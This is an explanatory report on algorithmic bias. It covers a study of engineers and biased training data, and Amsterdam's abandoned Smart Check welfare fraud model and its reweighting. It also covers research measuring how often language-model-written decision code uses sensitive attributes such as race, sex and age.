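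Some readers drew the opposite conclusion. VentureBeat apparently first ran its report under a headline saying that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected it as a misinterpretation. The researchers did find that two men's programs were more likely to make the same errors than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair worked better.

The benefit follows from a short formula. If two programs have errors with the same variance, the variance of their average is:

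variance × (1 + correlation) / 2

If two programs' errors each have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5, averaging their predictions reduces the standard deviation to 17.3 points, or to 14.1 if the errors are uncorrelated. But averaging cannot remove an error that both programs share. If each underestimates women by 18 points, so does the average. The finding is therefore a good argument that mixed teams improve accuracy, but much weaker evidence that they cure bias.

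The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. In a real team, members could talk one another out of mistakes. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021), which discusses the experiment, suggests that people from marginalized groups may be better at seeing the harm in choices such as which training data to use and how to measure performance. The experiment could not test this because the researchers made both choices themselves.

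### How far the result applies

The finding that data mattered most depends partly on how bad the data was, which the researchers chose. If the data set in the illustration had contained 150 of the 200 high-scoring women instead of 50, women's average would have been about 266, and the data would have caused an underestimate of four points rather than 18. Differences between engineers would have accounted for a larger share of the bias. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a bad sample can outweigh differences between the people who work with it, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in companies.

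Contrasting programmers with data also leaves out the people who choose the data. In this experiment, the researchers chose a sample biased against women and gave it to engineers who could not replace it. At a company, a manager or another engineer might have picked the sample because it was cheap. The Columbia engineers also had a sound target, the test score itself, so they could not make a mistake like Optum's.

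A rule learned from biased records can be less biased than the records themselves. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, studied real decisions on an online lending platform. They estimated that the evaluators showed two kinds of gender bias, one from their preferences and one from their beliefs about borrowers. Programs trained on the platform's data reduced both.

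*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* offers a possible explanation. In it, Cowgill models how a learned rule can improve on biased human decisions when those decisions are also inconsistent. If a recruiter who usually rejects women sometimes interviews one on a whim, the record will include how she did, and a program can learn from it. In the model, this is more likely to reduce bias than to eliminate it. The program at St George's could not learn this way because Franglen fitted it to the selectors' decisions and not to how students later performed.

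In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), people who build AI systems named their own habits of mind as a source of bias, including a tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. One said, "We cannot talk about bias in AI without talking about bias in ourselves." This is consistent with the experiment, since such habits could affect people's choice of data and target. But practitioners' accounts can't show how much difference the habits make.

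No one appears to have repeated the experiment, and the CV that Cowgill (2026) posted in May lists the study only as a 2020 conference paper. It would be worth repeating with engineers who use AI assistants. An assistant might make the technical corrections that most of the engineers didn't make, and using one could change how much an extra hour of human effort matters.

An assistant could also make the engineer's background matter in a new way. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) tested whether AI models write different software for different people. The researchers had two models generate 800 websites from requests that differed only in the demographic characteristics of the person asking. They also watched developers build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, to see how they distinguished bias from helpful personalization. In 2019, an engineer's age or sex could affect a program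 only through the engineer's own choices, but an assistant might act on what it knows about the user. (Bias tests on code from language models usually look at how the code treats the people it makes decisions about.)

### How arguments about bias affect managers

A less biased program helps only if managers use it. In January 2020, Cowgill and colleagues tested how arguments about bias affect that choice in two online studies, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants read one case about using AI to hire staff and another about using it to approve loans, each describing a gender or racial gap in the AI's decisions. The figures came from real research in which the existing process had a larger gap. A third of the participants saw that comparison automatically, a third could click to see it, and the rest were not told about it.

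In the first study, some managers read one of two opinion articles between the two cases. One, from Fortune, presented bias in AI as unavoidable. The other, from Harvard Business Review, argued that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each article changed managers' answers compared with reading neither.

| Managers' answers | "Bias is unavoidable" | "AI can be less biased than people" |
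|---|---|---|
| Positive view of the AI | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| Recommendation to adopt it | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Likelihood of lawsuits or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |
| Damage if these occurred | +0.06 | −0.14 |

These effects are modest. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile in willingness to adopt the AI. The reluctance persisted when managers imagined that engineers had spent six more months on the problem. Managers who had read that bias was unavoidable were also less likely to consider the existing process, although the AI compared favorably with it.

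The second study tested the complaint that mathematics gives AI a false air of objectivity. Managers read a report for or against the AI, written by either a sociologist or a physicist whose report repeated the same points in mathematical notation. The mathematical version raised recommendations to adopt the AI by 0.27 standard deviations when the report was favorable and lowered them by 0.21 when it was critical. A show of mathematics can therefore help critics of AI about as much as its supporters.

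The managers made hypothetical decisions, and at most half said they had, or might have, a job involving such choices. The two opinion articles also differed in more than their main argument, so the study can't show which part persuaded people. Still, the link with lawsuits is concerning. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human judgments are harder to audit, so a company that goes back to them may lower its legal risk without discriminating less.

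## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and drove many families into debt. Amnesty International (2023) attributes the scandal partly to a discriminatory algorithm that the authority used to look for suspects. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

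In 2019, the year the public learned about the tax authority's algorithm, Amsterdam began designing its own model for checking welfare applications, called Smart Check. It was a learned rule that picked out applications for investigation, and the city wanted it to be fair as well as accurate. The city hired consultants, tested the model for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views, but gave up in November 2023 after a pilot with real applicants. The main account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the journalists' own tests of the model.

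### How Smart Check scored an application

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants or turn up at their homes. Investigations can delay the first payment, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing such debts mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

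Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It works like a bank's points table, except that a learning procedure sets the points. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

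Amsterdam left gender, nationality and age out of the model, along with postal codes, which could have acted as a proxy for ethnicity. The Fraud Scorecard, an older tool the city had used, counted gender, parenthood, education and neighborhood as risk factors.

Smart Check was trained on data from about 3,400 past investigations. The target was whether city employees had judged a case "investigation-worthy," a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model could therefore pick up the staff's habits, as the program at St George's did. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warns of the same risk.

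The records also covered only people already selected for investigation. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

### Bias in the first version

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

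These comparisons use the city's chosen measure of fairness, which is the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials considered a needless investigation a burden and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the first version that show how much the comparisons depend on this choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
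|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because its flags on them were more likely to be wrong. Lighthouse Reports notes that such a gap could count as unequal treatment. The city rejected this measure as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions.

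The city's own measure has a weakness too. It divides by everyone, including the people the model was right to flag, so it shows a smaller gap than the false positive rate does. The false positive rate is the risk that an applicant who has done nothing wrong will be flagged, and it was 70% higher for non-Dutch people. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others merited investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, its measure would have shown no gap, but the risk for an applicant who did not merit investigation would still have been 28% for a Dutch person (15/53) and 37% for anyone else (15/40).

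The three measures of wrong flags are also accurate only if the staff's judgments were correct. If staff were too quick to label foreigners as worth investigating, the model wrongly flagged more of them than any of these figures show.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way as the model, which few organizations do before introducing one. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

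### How reweighting works

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias against migrants, so they turned to reweighting. This technique makes some training records count for more than others, so that group membership and the label are no longer related in the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave the standard formula:

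weight = number of such records expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number

Suppose staff reviewed 100 past investigations, 60 of people with a Western nationality and 40 of people with a non-Western one, and labelled 25 from each group investigation-worthy. That is 42% of the Western group and 63% of the non-Western group. If nationality and label were unrelated, half of each group would have the label, since 50 of the 100 have it overall.

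| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 25 | 30 | 1.20 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 35 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |

In training, each investigation-worthy non-Western case now counts as 0.8 of a person, and each innocent one as 1.33. This makes exactly half of each group investigation-worthy in the weighted data, without changing any labels.

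The city needed people's nationalities to calculate the weights, but the finished model still did not use nationality as an input, so the correction could work only through the other inputs. Suppose that non-Western applicants were more likely to have several addresses, and that applicants with several addresses were often labelled investigation-worthy. Reweighting would weaken the link between having several addresses and that label, so the model would add less to the score of anyone with several addresses, whatever their nationality.

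In the city's tests, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags, as the team wanted. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they did even worse by comparison after the change. The city had not checked its model for bias against parents.

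Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied such side effects in 3,000 simulated datasets. They point out that reweighting pushes a model toward equal selection rates, even when its users want to fix a difference in errors. In the simulations, models flagged more people in the group with fewer true cases after reweighting, and fewer people in the other group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so anyone checking only accuracy would have missed the shift. Ionescu and colleagues worry mostly about patients whose illness a model overlooks. In a fraud model, the people at risk are those in the group with fewer true cases, because they receive the extra flags. The simulated models used group membership as an input, and the effect may be harder to predict in a model that does not, such as Smart Check.

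### What happened in the pilot

Before the pilot, the city stated in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. Internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. An employee checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, and other staff investigated it and decided on the benefit.

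The bias reappeared, but against different people. The table shows which group had the larger share of wrong flags at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | First version | Reweighted version in tests | Reweighted version in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch (30% more) | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men (14% more) | Not corrected | Women (22% more) |

Smart Check also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, not fewer, and was about as likely to be right. The city gives a more favorable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

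The journalists' version is better supported because they published the figures behind it. But those figures came from the city, which ran the journalists' tests itself to protect applicants' privacy and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Neither version includes a comparison of the model and caseworkers on the same applications because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

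Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, and some of his colleagues wanted about another year to improve the model, but he could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition of the project, and he stopped it in late November 2023. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

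### Why the bias came back

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. In the training data, about half of the cases were investigation-worthy, so a score of 0.56 meant slightly better than even odds. Among ordinary applicants, far fewer cases are. If the true share was 7% and the inputs were as informative as before, the odds at that score would have been:

0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

This corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The city could have dealt with the problem by raising the threshold.

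The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The correction may have fitted the test data too closely. A team that adjusts a model until a gap disappears in one dataset should expect some gap, in either direction, in the next. The correction also worked only through inputs that correlated with nationality, so the same weights could have overcorrected if those correlations were different among the people who applied in 2023.

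The earlier test may also have missed some errors. Experts had re-investigated the applications that the first version flagged. If they did not also re-investigate those that the reweighted version flagged, they had weaker evidence about people whom only the new version flagged, and more of those people would have been Western because of the reweighting.

The measured bias also depends on the investigators. Because the label was open to interpretation, staff in the pilot may have cleared Dutch applicants more readily than the experts had in the test. That would have changed the figures even if the model had behaved as before.

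Chance could explain part of the result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, as in the real pilot, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias. The city may therefore have been right to call its bias analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive result was also a poor reason to continue.

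The city had some warning that this could happen. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. She concluded that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work as promised, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

### Whether the city should have tried

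The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

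The city removed age and some other inputs and continued with the model. Its account on Openresearch.amsterdam presents this as citizens playing a crucial role in development. That is generous to the city, because the council had asked it to abandon the model, and changing the inputs could not have met the objection about proportion. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and thought its members were afraid of another scandal. The city dissolved the council in January 2024 because, according to City of Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly.

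The council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports on a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected the use of AI in these decisions.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project had unfixable flaws. He warned that a model that was fair to migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women, or only those in certain neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also questioned whether a government may use data on past behavior to judge what citizens will do. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and treats risk profiling in general as an extension of systems that have long maintained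 social and racial hierarchies.

Officials and developers saw the attempt as responsible because the city tested the model, published what it found and stopped when the results were bad. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping, the city also chose to return to caseworkers who had their own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city did not systematically try to correct.

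Chen and Berkers have a good argument for correcting the caseworkers, but it gives little support to Smart Check, which the pilot had not shown to be fairer or more accurate. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always held that view. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits and burdensome paperwork instead.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, examined a similar model in Rotterdam. Its published advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), would allow such profiling only under strict conditions and in combination with random checks. Random checks would have shown Amsterdam how many errors occur among people whom nobody suspects, and given the city training data that did not depend on its staff's earlier suspicions. But they also subject some people to an investigation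 without any reason to suspect them.

### What the city did next

Caseworkers in Amsterdam resumed the first screening. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter from Groot Wassink to the council, shows that the concerns about staff were not only statistical. An outside commission was investigating an anonymous message about the welfare department, and the city did not yet know whether racism had occurred there.

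Other Dutch cities have been less open than Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Rotterdam's model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Rotterdam suspended it and admitted that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, had to file freedom of information requests with ten municipalities for their impact assessments and bias analyses. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found few independent evaluations of systems in actual use.

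Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city still uses algorithms elsewhere. In an October 2023 letter to the local court of audit, the City of Amsterdam (2023) wrote that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify requests for tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision. De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. The tax tool is closer to that idea, but it only helps people who have already sent in a request.

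## Decision code written by language models: how much bias tests find

Amsterdam spent about four years designing and testing Smart Check. A language model can write an application-screening program in seconds, and a developer can use it without checking which facts it relies on. Since 2023, researchers have been asking models to write functions (short pieces of program that take in facts and return an answer) for decisions such as hiring, lending and admissions. They then check whether the functions use sensitive attributes such as race, sex or age.

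Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, tested code written by ten language models. They found that each sensitive attribute appeared, on average, in about 59% of functions made of if-then rules and about 88% of programs that trained a learned rule. Such figures are easy to misread, because researchers count bias in different ways and using an attribute is not always unfair.

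### A biased function and an unbiased one

Suppose the bank with the points table asks a model for a function that approves or refuses loans. The request lists each applicant's income, years in the job and marital status. The model might return this code:

```python
def approve_loan(applicant):
    score = 0
    if applicant.income > 2000:
        score += 30
    if applicant.years_in_job >= 3:
        score += 20
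    if applicant.marital_status == "married":
        score += 10
    return score >= 40
```

An applicant who earns $2,400 a month and has just changed jobs scores 40 if she is married and 30 if she is single. The bank lends to her only if she is married. Without the two lines about marital status, the function would pass any of the usual tests:

```python
def approve_loan(applicant):
    score = 0
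    if applicant.income > 2000:
        score += 30
    if applicant.years_in_job >= 3:
        score += 20
    return score >= 40
```

### Three ways to check the code

One method is to read the conditions. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a program that looks for lines such as the one about marriage and records how many points each group gains or loses. A function counts as biased if the groups' points differ at all. The method and the tasks come from *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

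Researchers can also run the function in a paired test, on two applicants who differ only in marital status. The two methods can give different results. If the bank raised the threshold in the first function from 40 to 50, only applicants with both the income and the three years in the job would qualify, whether married or not. The function would then pass every paired test, but it would fail a reading of its conditions because the line about marriage would still be there.

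Paired tests also differ in how many changed decisions they allow. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, call a function biased if even one pair of people gets different results. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, run each function on a whole set of records and call it biased only if changing the attribute alters the decision for more than 10% of the people. They acknowledge that no theory dictates this threshold. If 8% of the bank's applicants had a good income and a new job, the first function would be biased by the single-pair standard but not by the 10% standard.

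Neither method suits a program that trains a learned rule, which might contain lines like these:

```python
features = ["income", "years_in_job", "marital_status"]
model.fit(past_loans[features], past_loans["repaid"])
```

These programs contain no condition about marriage to read, and a paired test would require running every program and training its model first. Bui and colleagues therefore had a language model list the inputs that each program used to make its prediction. The language model was right about 98% of the time on 126 programs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

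All these studies report some version of the code bias rate, the share of generated programs that a test counts as biased.

### Results for if-then rules

The first tests used extreme prompts. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave models two finished functions, one for finding bad cars and one for finding delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, named "find_disgusting_people," with ethnicity as an input. One model completed it by selecting everyone who was Hispanic. The researchers used 392 prompts of this kind, some with flattering adjectives, and counted 83% of the completions by Codex, an OpenAI coding model, as biased. It is hard to think of an innocent way to finish such a function, so the figure shows that Codex would continue an offensive pattern but is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary programming.

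Later studies used more realistic requests. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on practical tasks and found gender bias in between 13% and 49% of the functions they wrote.

Rabbi and colleagues used SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 tasks about decisions such as university awards, social benefits and licenses. An earlier version appeared in Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), *Bias Unveiled*. Each prompt gives relevant and sensitive facts about a person, followed by a neutrally worded request for a condition that selects the right people. In one example, a function meant to pick suitable journalists required a journalism degree and excluded transgender people.

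The rates ranged from 28% for Meta's coding model CodeLlama to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The rate was 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 40% for Google's codechat-bison.

In these overall rates, a function counts as biased if it fails on any of seven attributes, including education and employment status. The rates for single attributes are much lower.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
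|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven | 61% | 36% |
| Education | 35% | 18% |
| Employment status | 33% | 23% |
| Age | 31% | 15% |
| Gender | 21% | 5% |
| Race | 19% | 4% |

Claude 3 Haiku's functions were biased in 36% of cases, but they used employment status and education far more often than race or gender. GPT-3.5's average rate across the seven attributes is 25%. The 59% reported by Bui and colleagues is also an average across attributes, so it should not be compared with GPT-3.5's overall rate of 61%. If a prompt lists three sensitive attributes and each independently has a 59% chance of appearing in the code, 93% of the functions will use at least one.

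The rates also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, CodeLlama's rate rose from 28% to 65%, while codechat-bison's fell from 40% to 19%. This moved CodeLlama from the least biased of the four models to the second most biased.

The models differed in which groups they favored. When race affected the result, GPT-3.5 tended to favor Black people, while codechat-bison tended to favor white people. A company that switched models could therefore replace one bias with its opposite, and the overall bias rate would not show the change.

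Sun and colleagues tested nine models on hiring, college admissions and the ranking of patients for treatment. When the models wrote code without reasoning first, the average bias rate was 64%, ranging from 42% for hiring to 81% for medical treatment. In the medical tasks, income and insurance status counted as sensitive, along with race and gender.

### If-then rules compared with learned rules

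Most developers who want to predict something like loan repayment would train a model on past records rather than write the rule line by line, so Bui and colleagues argue that tests of if-then code miss much of the problem. They compared the two approaches on seven datasets often used in fairness research. The tasks included predicting income, reoffending, insurance charges and whether law graduates would pass the bar exam.

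The researchers wrote 50 versions of the request for each dataset. In one condition they asked for if-then rules, and in the other they asked for a program that trained a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree. Each prompt listed up to 11 ordinary attributes, two or three sensitive ones and three irrelevant ones (an ID number, a favorite color and a favorite prime number). It allowed the language model to use any of them but also told it to "only use useful attributes."

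The table gives the average share of programs that used a sensitive attribute, for five of the ten models and for all ten together.

| Model | If-then rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 74% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 41% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50% | 79% |
| Average of all ten | about 59% | about 88% |

GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, was the only closed commercial model in the study. Its bias rates were below average for both kinds of code, but almost four in five of its programs for learned rules used a given sensitive attribute. The researchers left it out of most of their follow-up experiments to save money.

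The rate was higher for learned rules than for if-then rules in every model, and in 178 of the 200 combinations of model, dataset and attribute. The if-then test sometimes missed the problem entirely. For example, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B made no statistically significant use of race in its if-then rules for predicting income, but included race in 94% of the programs that trained a model for the same task.

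The models were selective about which attributes on the list they used. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89% of the sensitive attributes and only 11% of the irrelevant ones. This rules out carelessness as the main explanation, but Bui and colleagues go further than the evidence when they call the inclusion of sensitive attributes "a deliberate choice." A model that followed the instruction to keep useful attributes, and selected them only for accuracy, would have produced the same pattern, because age helps to predict income and insurance charges and a favorite color does not.

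Including a sensitive attribute can also help correct bias. Amsterdam's team, for example, needed applicants' nationalities to reweight its training data. Bui and colleagues checked 90 of the programs by hand for such corrections and found none. The programs used race or sex in the same way as any other input.

### Why learned rules use more sensitive attributes

Part of the difference may come from how much code each attribute requires. Adding age to a list of inputs takes one word, but adding it to an if-then function takes a condition, a cutoff and a point value, which may lead the model to include only the most important attributes.

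An experiment with the crime dataset fits this explanation. Bui and colleagues varied the number of ordinary facts in the prompt from five to 90. With five, Llama 3.3 70B used sensitive attributes in 90% of its if-then functions. With 90, it used them in only 20%, presumably because it used other facts instead. Its rate for learned rules fell only from 95% to 93%.

The models noticed sensitive attributes about as well in programs for learned rules as in the other kind of code. When the researchers showed them finished code and asked whether it used any, their accuracy for the two kinds differed by less than 1.2 percentage points. Nobody has established why the models still used sensitive attributes more often when they wrote programs for learned rules.

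The gap also persisted on an easier task. When the models had to write only the part of the program that selects the data, sensitive attributes were still 16% more common than in if-then rules, so the complexity of the programs cannot be the main cause.

### How much the request decides

A prompt that lists race among the available facts suggests that race might be relevant. To measure the effect of such wording, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write functions that assess borrowers. One prompt required the model to use every fact on the list, and another let it choose the essential ones. The table shows the share of functions in which changing a fact altered the decision for more than 10% of 1,000 borrowers.

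| Fact about the borrower | Had to use every fact | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62% | 21% |
| Age | 85% | 94% |
| Job | 90% | 15% |
| Housing | 83% | 3% |
| Size of the loan | 86% | 90% |

When the model could choose which facts to use, bias by sex fell by two-thirds, from 62% to 21%. Most of the original bias therefore came from the instruction to use every fact, and a developer who tells a model to use every column in a spreadsheet should expect something similar. But some bias by sex remained even when the model was free to ignore sex, and bias by age increased. With fewer facts in the function, each could have more effect on the decision.

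GPT-4o seems to have treated some attributes as more acceptable to use than others. When it was free to choose, none of its functions for predicting income were biased by race, while 78% were biased by sex and 99% by age. Google's Gemini gave almost the same results, with 0%, 84% and 100%. In SocialBias-Bench, age also affected more functions than race did for all four models. Developers may have trained the models to be especially careful about race, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

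Whatever its cause, this caution depended on the prompt. Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that first asked GPT-4o which facts it would need for the decision, and then showed it the list. Bias by sex in loan decisions fell from 21% to 1%, but bias by race in predictions of reoffending rose from 7% to 80%. Bias rates like these therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, not to the model in general.

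Bui and colleagues partly answer the objection that their prompts invited the use of race. They point out that real datasets increasingly contain sensitive attributes, in part because laws such as the European Union's AI Act encourage organizations to collect them to check for bias. A developer who gives a model such a dataset's column names makes much the same request as the researchers did. The objection is stronger for the credit task, because the original records had no column for race and the researchers added one to the list.

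### What the code bias rate measures

The main dispute is whether using a sensitive attribute makes a program unfair. Bui and colleagues rely on fairness through unawareness, so they count it as a violation whenever a program uses such an attribute as an input.

The standard is too strict for some decisions. SocialBias-Bench includes 60 tasks about health exams and programs, and treats age and gender as sensitive. A function that offered cholesterol tests only to people over 40 would fail a paired test on age, although doctors have good reasons to consider age. The current kidney formula would fail too, because it uses age and sex.

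The rate also doesn't show which groups benefit. In the admissions tasks that Sun and colleagues used, parents' income is a sensitive attribute and any difference in points counts as bias. A function that gave applicants from poor families an extra point would therefore count as biased, as would one that took a point away from them. One function they collected gave applicants an extra point for being male or for belonging to a minority. Many people would object to the point for being male and some would defend the point for belonging to a minority, but the rate doesn't separate the two.

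Nor does the rate show how large a bias is. Sun and colleagues supplement it with a measure called preference entropy, which is 1 when every group gets the same points and approaches 0 when one group gets them all. If a function gives men two points and women one, men's share of the points is 2/3 and women's is 1/3:

−(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.92

This looks nearly balanced. If the function gives men one point and women none, the measure is close to 0. Men are one point ahead in both cases, so the two functions make the same decisions if the threshold is adjusted to match.

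Learned rules add a further uncertainty, because a program that lists sex as an input may give it a large weight, a small one or almost none, depending on the training data. An if-then function that adds points for being male, by contrast, favors men whenever it runs. Bui and colleagues accept this and describe their figures as a measure of the risk of discrimination. Their comparison shows convincingly that sensitive attributes appear more often in programs for learned rules, but not that those programs would make more unfair decisions.

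The rate can also be too low, because none of the three methods tests for proxies. The bank's second function passes every test, but it gives 20 points for three years in the same job, which disadvantages young applicants. Optum's health risk score would have passed a test for race, and the first version of Smart Check would have passed one for nationality. Both Bui and colleagues and Rabbi and colleagues list proxies among the things their tests cannot detect.

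Paired tests can also miss bias against a combination of attributes. Suppose a function refuses only women over 60. A test that changes the sex of a 30-year-old finds nothing, and neither does one that changes the age of a man. A test can detect the rule only if it changes the age of a woman or the sex of someone over 60.

A more informative test would run the programs on real records and compare their errors for different groups, as the Columbia researchers did with the engineers' programs. That would catch proxies and show how much each bias mattered. It would also take more work, since every program would have to run correctly and every learned rule would need training. None of the four studies of decision code from 2026 did this, so their rates are best read as showing how often warning signs appear. Developers who find marital status in a loan function have a reason to ask why it is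 there, but they still have to check the results if it is absent.

### Whether the user's identity changes the code

A model might also write better or worse code depending on who asks. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, using 1,055 programming puzzles that had nothing to do with people. They gave each puzzle to a model once without describing the user and 18 times with descriptions that varied the user's nationality, gender and experience, such as a Brazilian woman with one year of experience.

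Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the puzzles without a description of the developer and an average of 66.0% with one. All 18 descriptions lowered its score, but only one drop was statistically significant. It solved 64.0% when the developer was described as non-binary and Indian with little experience.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite effect. It solved 36.7% of the puzzles without a description and 41.2% with one, and all 18 differences were significant. This result is doubtful because many of the model's answers were cut off: 275 without a description, compared with an average of 203 with one. The reported scores match those calculated by counting cut-off answers as wrong. If they were counted that way, the 72 additional cut-off answers alone could have lowered the score without a description by up to 6.8 percentage points, more than the difference of 4.5.

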